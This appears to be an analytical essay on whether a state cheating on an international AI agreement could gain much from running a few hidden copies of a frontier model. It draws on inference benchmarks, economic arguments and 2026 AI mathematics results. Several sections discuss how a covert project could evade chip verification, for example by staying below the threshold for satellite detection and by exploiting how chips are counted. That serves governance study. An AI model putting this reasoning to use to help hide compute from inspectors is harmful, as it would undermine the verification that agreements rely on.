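# High-leverage uses of a covert AI model that need only a few running copies

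## What a running copy is and what it takes to run one

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how far states can develop AI. States that signed one would be tempted to cheat. A state could open most of its AI chips to inspection and secretly run a capable model on a few hidden ones. How much that would matter depends on what a model can do on so few chips.

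The models discussed here are large language models, programs that read and write text. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and practice problems through thousands of chips, often for months, to produce the model's parameters, or weights, a long list of numbers that determines how it responds. In inference, somebody loads those weights onto chips and runs the model to get output. The model reads and writes in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and produces a single stream of output one token at a time. The strongest models now mostly work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps with tools, for instance by running code and reading the result before going on.

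One position holds that a few copies of a covert AI model could bring a state a large strategic gain, because some gains come from a single idea, such as a flaw in a rival's cipher or a design for a weapon. Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discusses the related case of a stolen model in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He points out that a thief who wants high performance on a small number of tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, does not need to run the model at scale.

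The other position is that AI confers power through the volume of work it does. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that a country with ten times the computing power of its competitor has in effect ten times as many AI agents, or "employees", working for it. On this view, a handful of copies is only a small workforce, however capable each copy is.

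Both positions assume that the state already has the model, which is reasonable. Training may occupy tens of thousands of chips, as Heim notes, but the trained model is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. A state might have trained it before the agreement began, stolen it, or downloaded it from a developer that publishes its weights. The count of computing therefore leaves out training and starts with inference.

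### Why agreements count chips

A model file is easier to copy and hide than the chips needed to run it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, recommends computing power as a point of control because advanced AI needs a great deal of it and because inspectors can detect, restrict and measure it. A few firms also control most of it, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The alternative is to inspect the models themselves, but nobody can yet reliably verify a model's inner workings for another party.

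The proposals follow this logic. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that they rely largely on hardware: chip registries, inspectors in data centres, and tracking from the factory onward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its scheme to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors don't have to intrude on smaller activities.

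If the tracking works, a state that wants to cheat can get no new chips and must use those it hid before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit for comparing stocks). Below that, power draw is a poor clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calculates that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. Purchases, technicians and possible whistleblowers could still reveal a site, but a smaller site involves fewer of them, so a careful cheat has good reason to stay small.

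A cheat would not necessarily be short of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A state that prepared early might hide a great many. The hard and interesting case for the few-copies position is a state that could not hide many chips or did not dare to.

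### Counting copies

Comparing cases needs a common unit. A running copy here means one continuous stream of work at 40 output tokens a second, so that

copies = output tokens ÷ (40 × seconds of work)

Suppose a model writes 100 million tokens in a three-day run. One copy writes about 10.4 million tokens in three days (259,200 seconds), so the run amounts to 9.6 copies, or about 10.

The figure of 40 tokens a second is a convention, but a realistic one. The totals in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), for a run with about 10,000 agents, work out to 41 tokens a second per agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, according to the newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*. At 40, a copy produces about 3.5 million tokens a day, or 2.6 million words. A typist working eight hours a day at 60 words a minute would need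 about 90 days to write that much, although much of a model's output is intermediate working that nobody reads.

The formula leaves out waiting and reading. An agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish, so several agents may share the output of one copy. Reading a prompt also takes computing, sometimes a lot. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) set aside 96 chips for reading and 160 for writing. A project whose agents read long documents therefore needs more hardware than its output suggests.

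### Memory sets the floor

To run at normal speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the chips. A model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB, so the model needs eight of them, which together hold 1,128 GB. A server usually has eight chips, as does the test machine that *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) describes. With 80 GB chips, the model would need thirteen, and therefore two servers.

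A covert project needs very little to run one ordinary copy. The minimum is eight chips, which draw about 10 kilowatts at Scher and Thiergart's rate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips.

Most large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an openly published Chinese model that appears in much of the evidence below, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the minimum memory required, because the next token may use different experts and all of them must be available.

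Two methods reduce what it takes to run a copy. The first is to store the weights at lower precision. DeepSeek's later V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but figures from a simulation by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RoofLang*, imply that its weights take up only about 850 GB, because most of them use half a byte. The second is to keep weights in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports that the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 runs this way at 22.4 tokens a second, a little over half a copy. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model as large as V3, adding a second stream raised the total to only 33.6 tokens a second. A single unusual machine can therefore run one slow copy, but not many more.

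### How one server carries many copies

An ordinary server does carry many more, because for every token a chip takes longer to fetch the relevant weights from memory than to do the arithmetic with them. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that a DeepSeek-style model running 64 streams on sixteen H20 chips spends 14.7 milliseconds per step reading the weights and 3.0 on the arithmetic. Since the arithmetic units are idle most of the time, the server can fetch the weights once and use them for the next token of many streams together, a technique known as batching.

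*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that an H200 machine produced thirteen times as much total output when it ran 32 streams together instead of one. The time per token in each stream rose from 5.3 milliseconds to 12.8, which slowed each stream from 189 tokens a second to 78.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published in March 2025 for one day of its commercial service at the end of February. A server with eight H800 chips, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, generated an average of 14,800 tokens a second. By the convention of 40 tokens a second per copy, that is 370 copies. The actual streams ran at about 20 tokens a second, so the server was running about 740 of them at once.

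Keeping every stream at the full 40 tokens a second reduces each chip's total output. Zuo and colleagues at Huawei measured this for DeepSeek-R1 on the company's Ascend chips. At about 20 tokens a second per stream, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second in total. At 40 per stream the total was 974, or 195 copies for every eight chips, and at 67 it was 538.

All these numbers come from large installations, which spread a model across more chips than a hidden site with one or two servers could. Huawei used a group of 160 chips to generate text, with one expert on each half-chip. The open-source group LMSYS reached 22,300 tokens a second per server with twelve servers working together (*Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025).

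The research firm SemiAnalysis provides a more cautious estimate, from tests that use prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip, with each user getting 50 a second. The 982 includes tokens read, and only about a ninth of it is output, so eight chips can run roughly 20 copies. In *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, the same test on a newer chip with a larger, 1.6-trillion-parameter model gives about 35 copies.

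| Source | Chips and model | Conditions | Output tokens/s per eight chips | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | H100, DeepSeek (671 billion) | short inputs, twelve servers | 22,300 | about 560 |
| Atlas Cloud | H800, DeepSeek-V3/R1 | DeepSeek's own service, about 20 tokens/s per stream | 14,800 | 370 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Ascend 910, DeepSeek-R1 | 40 tokens/s per stream, group of 160 chips | 7,800 | 195 |
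| SemiAnalysis | B200, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | 50 tokens/s per stream, reading included | 1,400 | about 35 |
| SemiAnalysis | H200, DeepSeek-R1 | 50 tokens/s per stream, reading included | 870 | about 20 |

For a small covert site, the lower rows are probably the better guide, since the same few chips would also have to do the reading. Even so, the smallest ordinary installation can run twenty copies. The first copy needs a whole server, but the next nineteen require almost no additional hardware, so a state that can run one copy at full speed can usually run a small team.

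A site with 10,000 H200s, about the size at which satellites start to detect sites reliably, has 1,250 servers and would run 25,000 copies at the lowest rate in the table. A project limited to a few copies therefore either faces very good chip tracking or stays far smaller than it would need to be to avoid satellite detection alone.

Weak chips also run copies better than their ratings suggest. Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, does about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic. In LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), a server of H20s still generated 5,700 tokens a second, enough for about 140 copies. That is a quarter of the H100 result above, though with longer inputs. By arithmetic, eight H20s amount to little more than one H100-equivalent. An inspector who counts stocks in H100-equivalents would badly underestimate their capacity for inference, where memory matters most.

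### What long contexts and larger models do

Everything a model has read and written so far on a task is its context, and the server keeps a record of it in memory for each stream. For the DeepSeek-style model in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, that record takes 70 KB per token. The trillion-parameter model on eight H200s left 128 GB free. If its record also took 70 KB per token, that space would hold about 365 streams at 5,000 tokens of context each (close to the average in DeepSeek's service), or 14 streams at 128,000 tokens each. Both numbers are on the high side because real servers need some of that space for other things. *The qs Inequality* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek-V3 spread over 64 chips could handle only one sequence at a time at 128,000 tokens.

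Research agents tend to build up long contexts, so the memory each context takes up matters to a covert project. Designers have made the most progress on reducing this memory. By Yang and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro stores a context of 64,000 tokens in under 0.3 GB, about a fifteenth of what 70 KB per token would need. Longer contexts still limit how many streams can run at once. In their simulation of 64 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, going from 64,000 tokens to a million cuts the maximum number of V4 Pro streams from 32,768 to 2,048. Those are ceilings under ideal conditions, but the sixteenfold drop is what one would expect from contexts sixteen times as long.

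Larger models have more weights to store and to fetch. Yang and colleagues write the memory traffic for each new token as

(*P* + *B* × *T*) ÷ *B*

where *P* is the size of the weights, *B* the number of streams in the batch, and *T* the amount of stored context that the chips read for each stream. A big batch spreads *P* thin. It does nothing about *T*, which every stream pays in full. That is why size alone is a poor predictor. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is less than twice as large as V4 Pro, yet V4 Pro's peak output in the simulation is 9.3 times as high at 64,000 tokens, mostly because K3 reads far more stored context per token. K3's weights, about 1,500 GB, would also overflow a server of eight H200s.

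The number of copies can also rise without new chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that better software raised V4 Pro's output on B200 chips by a factor of about 1.7 in the six weeks after release. Much of that software is public, so a covert project could download it.

### Fewer copies of a better worker

So far a copy has meant a fixed rate of writing, but the same model does better on many problems if it writes more before answering, which is called inference scaling. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, made inference scaling prominent. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose as the company gave it more computing per question. The extra computing occupies chips for longer. In Heim's example, a model that used to answer in one second now takes ten, and nobody else can use those chips during that time.

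Ord points out that if developers reach a given level of ability by using a hundred times more inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. DeepSeek's 370 copies would shrink to fewer than four workers running at full pace, and a small server with 20 copies could not sustain even one. Ord adds that one could equally think of the number of workers as unchanged and each as a hundred times slower, since the amount of work done per day is the same.

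That is bad news for anyone who wants a large AI workforce, but it can both hurt and help a covert project. Ord observes that a user can run much more inference on a few important tasks, perhaps 1,000 times more for a hard mathematical problem than for an easy one, and so raise an older model to the level of a newer one on those tasks. A state with one server can do this for a single urgent question. The gains often level off, and Ord expects the largest ones on tasks where somebody can check the answer objectively, such as certain kinds of mathematics and programming. When nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, additional inference mainly produces more text to read.

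Extra inference can mean running more copies in parallel or running one copy for longer, and the conversion formula gives the same result for both. The hypothetical run of 100 million tokens could be ten copies working for three days, one copy working for 29 days, or a thousand copies working for 42 minutes. Parallel copies can try different approaches, but somebody has to pick the best result, and the job has to be one that can be split up. A single long run can build each step on the last, but it also carries early mistakes forward, and its context keeps growing.

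A state also cannot combine many copies into one very fast one. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts the ceiling for a single stream at about 67 tokens a second on one typical hardware layout, because the chips must exchange data for each token before they can start on the next. Far faster links between chips would in theory raise that ceiling to about 1,200. On ordinary equipment, a copy with three days to advise a leader in a crisis generates 10 million tokens at the standard rate and perhaps 17 million at the ceiling. A copy working on a mathematical problem for a year generates 1.3 billion at the standard rate.

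## The argument that advantage comes from mass deployment

One copy's 1.3 billion tokens a year is very little compared with what a large stock of chips can produce. If the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips all ran models at the lowest rate in the table above, they would sustain about 50 million copies at once. On the mass-deployment view, who gains power from AI depends largely on this difference in output.

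The best-known image of mass deployment is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It consists of millions of copies of one model working separately or together. Amodei expects much of the benefit to come through research, for instance in biology and neuroscience. Others expect most of the copies to do ordinary work.

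The argument is roughly that a state's power rests on its total output, including goods, weapons and research. A single insight raises that total slowly, because people still have to put it to use in laboratories, factories and offices. Meanwhile, rivals learn of the insight or reach it themselves, and the state with more capacity gains more from it.

### Output adds up

Heim's comparison of computing power to a workforce implies that a state can own a good model and still miss most of its benefits if it has too few chips to run it widely. Speaking to ChinaTalk, Heim did not expect American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China to have an immediate effect on systems that need around 20,000 chips to train. Heim suggested that the more important question might be whether China had enough chips to serve such systems to large numbers of users.

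Inference scaling strengthens this point. Ord argues that as performance comes to depend on it, having the weights matters somewhat less and having the chips matters more. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* goes further, arguing that a small initial lead in inference capacity can compound into a decisive one because AI now helps to develop AI. This is a forecast from an article written to support tighter export controls, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible.

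Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the most detailed economic case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They estimate how much of past growth came from research. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add about the same again for publicly funded research, which brings the contribution of research to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and most of the rest from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

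They then compare what a country would gain by automating different kinds of work. In the American economy, a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they put at around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. The country also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour. Automating the work the country now spends the most on, which is mostly ordinary work, would therefore create the most economic value. The larger economy could then pay for more machines, which would raise output again.

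Erdil and Barnett accept that the statistics may understate the contribution of research, because its benefits spread too widely to trace. They answer that even if one credits research with all growth in efficiency, a 1% increase in research raises output by about 0.3%, half the figure for labour. They also concede that a technology that automated only research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but their claim is about where most of the value lies. As the reply *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* observes, this claim is at odds with the usual story, in which an intelligence explosion comes before an industrial one.

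If this argument is right, a covert project with twenty copies would gain little, because they can't noticeably add to a workforce of millions. A state with a much bigger hidden site would struggle to keep its AI model secret while spreading it through the economy, because Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to displace workers on a scale that most people would notice.

### Ideas run into bottlenecks

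Most research involves a lot besides thinking. Erdil and Barnett judged that a system capable only of abstract reasoning could do six of the fourteen tasks on a standard list for medical scientists, including writing papers and grant applications, but only one of the five most important. The other four required someone to handle toxic materials, prepare tissue samples or direct a study. Most of that work would remain after an AI model proposed a drug.

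Economists describe how badly a shortage of one input holds back the rest with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A high value means that one input can easily replace another. Below 1, the scarce input sets a limit on output, however much there is of the others. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Nobody has a good estimate for research, but it is easy to work out what 0.7 would imply there. Suppose that progress depends equally on reasoning (*R*) and experiments (*E*):

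progress = (½ × *R*^−0.43 + ½ × *E*^−0.43)^−2.33

If reasoning and experiments both start at 1, progress is 1. With the same experiments, ten times as much reasoning raises progress to 2.4, a hundred times as much raises it to 3.7, and an unlimited amount raises it to only 5. The equal weights are an assumption, but the shape of the curve does not depend on them.

The economists Jones and Tonetti found the same pattern across a whole economy, using a model of automation fitted to historical growth. In their model, automation accelerates growth, but the acceleration is "remarkably slow" because people still perform some tasks. These slow tasks, which they call "weak links", hold back everything else.

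This part of the argument gives large fleets only limited support. On the curve above, the first hundredfold increase in reasoning almost quadruples progress, and all further increases add about a third. A state that puts a million copies to work on the theory of a single drug may therefore get little more than a state with a hundred. The larger fleet has a clear advantage only if its extra copies also relieve the shortage, for example by running laboratories or designing and building equipment. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to help in this way, because they think that even once it can do all research tasks, it will speed up science mainly by automating the work around research.

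### Ideas spread more easily than chips

Erdil and Barnett point out that companies fail to capture most of the value of their own research because others use the results too. A state with a new idea has the same problem once it uses the idea in public. Its rivals see that the idea can work, which is often a large part of what they need to know.

Chips are different, because a rival doesn't gain any by learning how many a data centre has. Tom Davidson uses this distinction in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, which is about an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. Davidson writes that progress in software is likely to leak to covert projects, while progress in hardware is not. A covert project can therefore take many of its ideas from the outside world but still have only the chips it started with. Davidson suggests widening the gap between legitimate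 and covert projects by favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and by designing legitimate software to run badly on the chips a covert project is likely to have.

All this makes computing power a more durable advantage than knowledge, though this reasoning applies less to an idea that its owner keeps secret.

### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors applied this reasoning to a state that cheats on an AI agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. They present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the agreement, the United States and China move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that the other side can inspect, and they require companies to publish their AI research. This delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030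 to 2040. The permitted AI fleets keep growing and eventually do most of the world's work.

A competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the agreement, could obtain an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance of detection. The branch of the scenario that follows a covert project assumes about 500,000, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

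Those numbers are far larger than any in the few-copies case. The conversion below uses the most cautious rate from the earlier table, 20 copies per eight chips, and treats one H200 as one H100-equivalent. This conversion is rough because inference depends heavily on memory and future models may be larger.

| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Running copies |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 20 |
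| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 1.25 million |
| Median estimate before detection | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |
| World, start of 2029 | 200 million | 500 million |

In the scenario, the covert project has 62,500 times as many chips as a single server and could run more than a million copies, which is mass deployment by any ordinary standard, but it is still expected to lose.

Kokotajlo made this argument in a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said that if the agreement covers enough of the world's computing, the rest cannot support fast enough AI progress to beat the open projects, even if one state gathers all of it in one place. The authors treat computing as a main driver of progress, partly because researchers need it for experiments. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research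 and development, so the open projects together have about 200 times as much computing for research as the hidden project has for everything.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports that this share would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

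One reader found the hidden project's timeline baffling. The leading companies are about a year away from superintelligence when the agreement takes effect, yet the project seems to need more than ten years, until about 2044, to get there.

Forethought attributes a rule of thumb to the scenario's writers: ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the rule also holds for reductions in computing, a project with a two-hundredth of the world's research computing would work about 40 times more slowly than the whole world. A leading company is a somewhat fairer comparison, since the world's research is split among several companies. A company with a fifth of the research computing would have 40 times as much as the hidden project and would move about thirteen times as fast, so a year of its progress would take the hidden project about thirteen years.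 Ideas leaking from the open projects would shorten this, and the scenario's own model has many more parts, but under this rule a delay of ten years or more is not surprising.

The hidden project's share of the world's computing also shrinks. On Davidson's reading of the scenario, the total grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A hidden stock that began at 1% of the total would fall to 0.01% in 2033 and 0.0001% in 2040, even if none of its chips broke.

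Kokotajlo limits the claim to a couple of years, and told 80,000 Hours that over decades a project of this size "would be able to do all sorts of things". The estimates also cover only the race to build better AI, not what a state could do with the model it already has.

### What a hidden model is worth depends on what rivals run

In the discussion of the scenario on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why governments capable of such an agreement would not go further and destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips might bring much more strategic advantage in a world that had dismantled its AI than it would under Plan A.

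In the author's scenario for how that could happen, by 2040 the economy has recovered and people have learned to live without computers, while talks on restarting AI drag on. The hidden project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient since 2030 and is a few years from fully automating AI research.

At the rate used above, 100,000 chips can run about 250,000 copies, whether under Plan A or after a general dismantling. Under Plan A, the chips amount to 0.05% of the computing that existed in 2029, so rivals of the state hiding them can do two thousand times as much work as it can, and the chips' share falls every year. After a general dismantling, they could run most of the AI on earth.

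The reader who had proposed the dismantling was not convinced, for some good reasons. AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, the reader thought, so a hidden project that can't replace them will gradually lose its computing capacity. It would also have trouble turning intelligence into power. If it started building robots, chip factories or fleets of drones in a world that had none, others would notice and could attack. Under Plan A, by contrast, the world already contains enormous data centres, robots and automated factories, and a cleverer hidden model might help its owner take over some of them.

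A rival's large fleet has two opposite effects. It makes the hidden project's own output trivial by comparison, but it also supplies equipment that a hidden model could use if the model's owner gained control of it. The author did not think it obvious which world was more dangerous. For a project with only a few copies, the first effect probably matters more, because such a project would struggle to seize and run anything large.

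In a world without other AI, the 250,000 copies running on 100,000 hidden chips could outnumber the specialists in almost any field, but the twenty copies running on eight chips could not. A large state employs thousands of mathematicians, engineers and analysts, so twenty more, even very fast ones, matter only if they can do something the human experts can't do in time. The value of a very small project therefore depends on how good the model is compared with the people on the other side, and on how many models those people have.

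### Whether the argument covers ideas

The case for mass deployment is strongest where advantage depends on the amount of work done. One brilliant drone pilot, programmer or factory planner cannot replace a hundred thousand others. The argument has several gaps when applied to ideas.

Erdil and Barnett's economic evidence measures growth, and a strategic gain may not appear in growth at all. A state that reads its rival's messages gains a great deal while adding almost nothing to economic output. Their estimate for research is also an average over an enormous number of projects, most of which make small improvements to products. That average doesn't limit how much the single most valuable result could be worth to a state that is looking for only one.

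Bottlenecks also vary by field. A medical scientist needs a laboratory for most of the important tasks on Erdil and Barnett's list, while a mathematician needs one for almost none. A model faces few bottlenecks when writing down the answer solves the problem, but when the answer is an aircraft design, nearly all of the work remains.

The claim that rivals soon match an idea is harder to judge, because it depends on how many of them are looking. Discovery can be pictured as a lottery in which every copy working on a problem draws one ticket an hour. If a hidden team has *n* copies and its rivals have *m* on the same problem, then

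chance that the hidden team is first = *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

Suppose a problem takes an average of 100,000 hours of work by one copy, and each hour is equally likely to produce the solution. A hidden team of twenty copies working alone would expect to solve it in 5,000 hours, or about seven months. If rivals with 500 million copies assigned one in every million to the same problem, they would have 500 copies working on it, and the hidden team's chance of solving it first would fall to one in 26. Even if the hidden team won, the rivals would on average solve the problem about eight days later, which may be enough time to read some intercepted messages but not to build a weapon.

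Real research is less random than this, because good work builds on earlier work and 500 copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Still, the calculation shows that a hidden team most needs a question nobody else is working on. If *m* is zero, the rivals' other 500 million copies make no difference. A rival might overlook the question, fail to see its value, or have promised to leave it alone.

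That last possibility weakens Kokotajlo's reply to people who fear small covert projects. He told 80,000 Hours that if a hidden group could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny amount of computing, the main projects could do it much sooner, probably in a few months. This seems right as a comparison of abilities. But under an agreement the main projects have stopped trying, and their large fleets, busy with permitted work, would not get there first. They could resume if their owners found out about the hidden group in time and decided to end or suspend the agreement.

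Ideas about AI itself raise the same issue, since a good enough idea would make the shortage of chips less important. In the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks whether the modeling allows for a covert project that rushes to develop a more brain-like architecture. The reply is that sudden leaps made with much less computing than the leading projects have are rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. It is reasonable to bet against such a leap in any given year, but less so over the decade the hidden project has, because a state needs only one.

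The lottery comparison also holds only if every copy is equally good, which an agreement may prevent. In Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable the permitted models may be and raise it together. A state that hid a model above the ceiling might be able to solve problems that its rivals' models could not. Inference scaling could make up some of the difference, but if the permitted models can't solve a problem however long they work, adding another million copies would not help.

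## Open mathematical problems solved with a few dozen agents

Mathematics is a good test of whether a few copies of a model can produce a breakthrough. The work needs no laboratory, a computer can check a finished proof, and in 2026 AI companies published enough about several of their results for outsiders to estimate roughly how much computing they took.

### The zeros of the zeta function

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was still open, is about the Riemann zeta function, which describes the distribution of the prime numbers. If it is true, all the function's nontrivial zeros (the relevant points where it equals zero) lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had been unable to prove this for every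 zero, but over several decades they had raised the proven share to 41.6%.

Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of short programs, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

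The proof combines published work by other people. In 1973 Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they required assuming the hypothesis. More recently Aryan, followed by Baluyot and three co-authors, found ways to drop that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. Claude put all the zeros into one algebraic object, where those on the line contribute a positive part and those off it a negative part, and then used a sum and a sum of squares to work out how large the positive part must be. A simpler example shows how this is possible. If a list of numbers has a positive sum *S*, and their squares add up to *Q*, then at least *S*² ÷ *Q* of the numbers must be positive, and one can know this without finding out which ones they are.

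To check the result, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples, prove it again from scratch, and search 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude worked with another employee on a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total. If Claude wrote all of them during the day and a half (129,600 seconds), then

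31,000,000 ÷ (40 × 129,600) = 6.0 copies

The real average was probably lower, since some of the tokens came from the first session. Six copies can serve sixty agents because the agents don't all write at once. One copy would have needed nine days to write as much.

At the most cautious rate given earlier, an eight-chip server runs 20 copies, so the whole effort would have used less than a third of one server. Reading the papers would add to that, and a model too large for one server would need two or three. That would still be very little hardware for an advance of this size on a question that specialists had worked on for decades.

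### The unit-distance problem

Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Put *n* points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A simple square grid gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with

*n*^(1 + *C* ÷ log log *n*)

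pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this, and most mathematicians agreed. The model showed that for infinitely many values of *n* there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

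Erdős's grid relies on whole numbers and their simplest extension, the numbers *a* + *bi*. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose additional symmetries produce more pairs of points at distance one. Algebraic number theorists knew the tools well, but nobody expected them to matter for a problem about points on a plane. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, gives a shorter version of the argument that the nine of them had verified.

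OpenAI was running a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this was one that the model solved. The company later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the published chart shows the model succeeding only half the time even with the largest token budget. A patient user could make repeated attempts, and if these are independent, four have a 94% chance of producing at least one proof. But OpenAI measured the 50% rate on a problem it already knew the model could solve, so it is weak evidence of how likely the model is to solve another problem.

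The announcement did not give the number of tokens. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated it from the 120 pages of summarised reasoning that OpenAI released. If the summary is a twentieth as long as the original, the full reasoning ran to 2,400 pages, or at most one to two million tokens, and cost no more than about $100. The factor of twenty is a guess. At two million tokens, one running copy could have written the successful attempt in 14 hours. If the true number was five times higher, it would have needed three days.

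The cost was so low partly because the problem suited a language model. Most mathematicians thought the conjecture was true, so few looked for a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such methods take a long time and often fail, according to Understanding AI. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Tsimerman says AI models can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

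OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about covering a network with loops. OpenAI had told the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. If all 64 had written without a pause, they would have needed four servers at the cautious rate, and agents usually pause a lot. The proof was short and mostly combined methods people had already tried. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests that a reputation for difficulty keeps experts away from some problems, and he expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard ones.

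This is encouraging for a small covert project because it suggests that a neglected approach to a famous problem can be as good a target as a problem nobody else is working on. A few copies can spend a week on an approach that a human expert would give up on after an afternoon.

Expert guidance can also make up for a weaker model. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5, which anybody could use, could disprove the unit-distance conjecture when given a small hint. A state with good mathematicians might therefore get more out of an older model than its unaided results suggest. Its rivals might too, and the news that a solution exists may be the only hint they need.

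### Ten results for $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published ten more results, all from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, a disproof of a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, and a proof that a basic problem about lattices is hard to solve even approximately. No one had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade.

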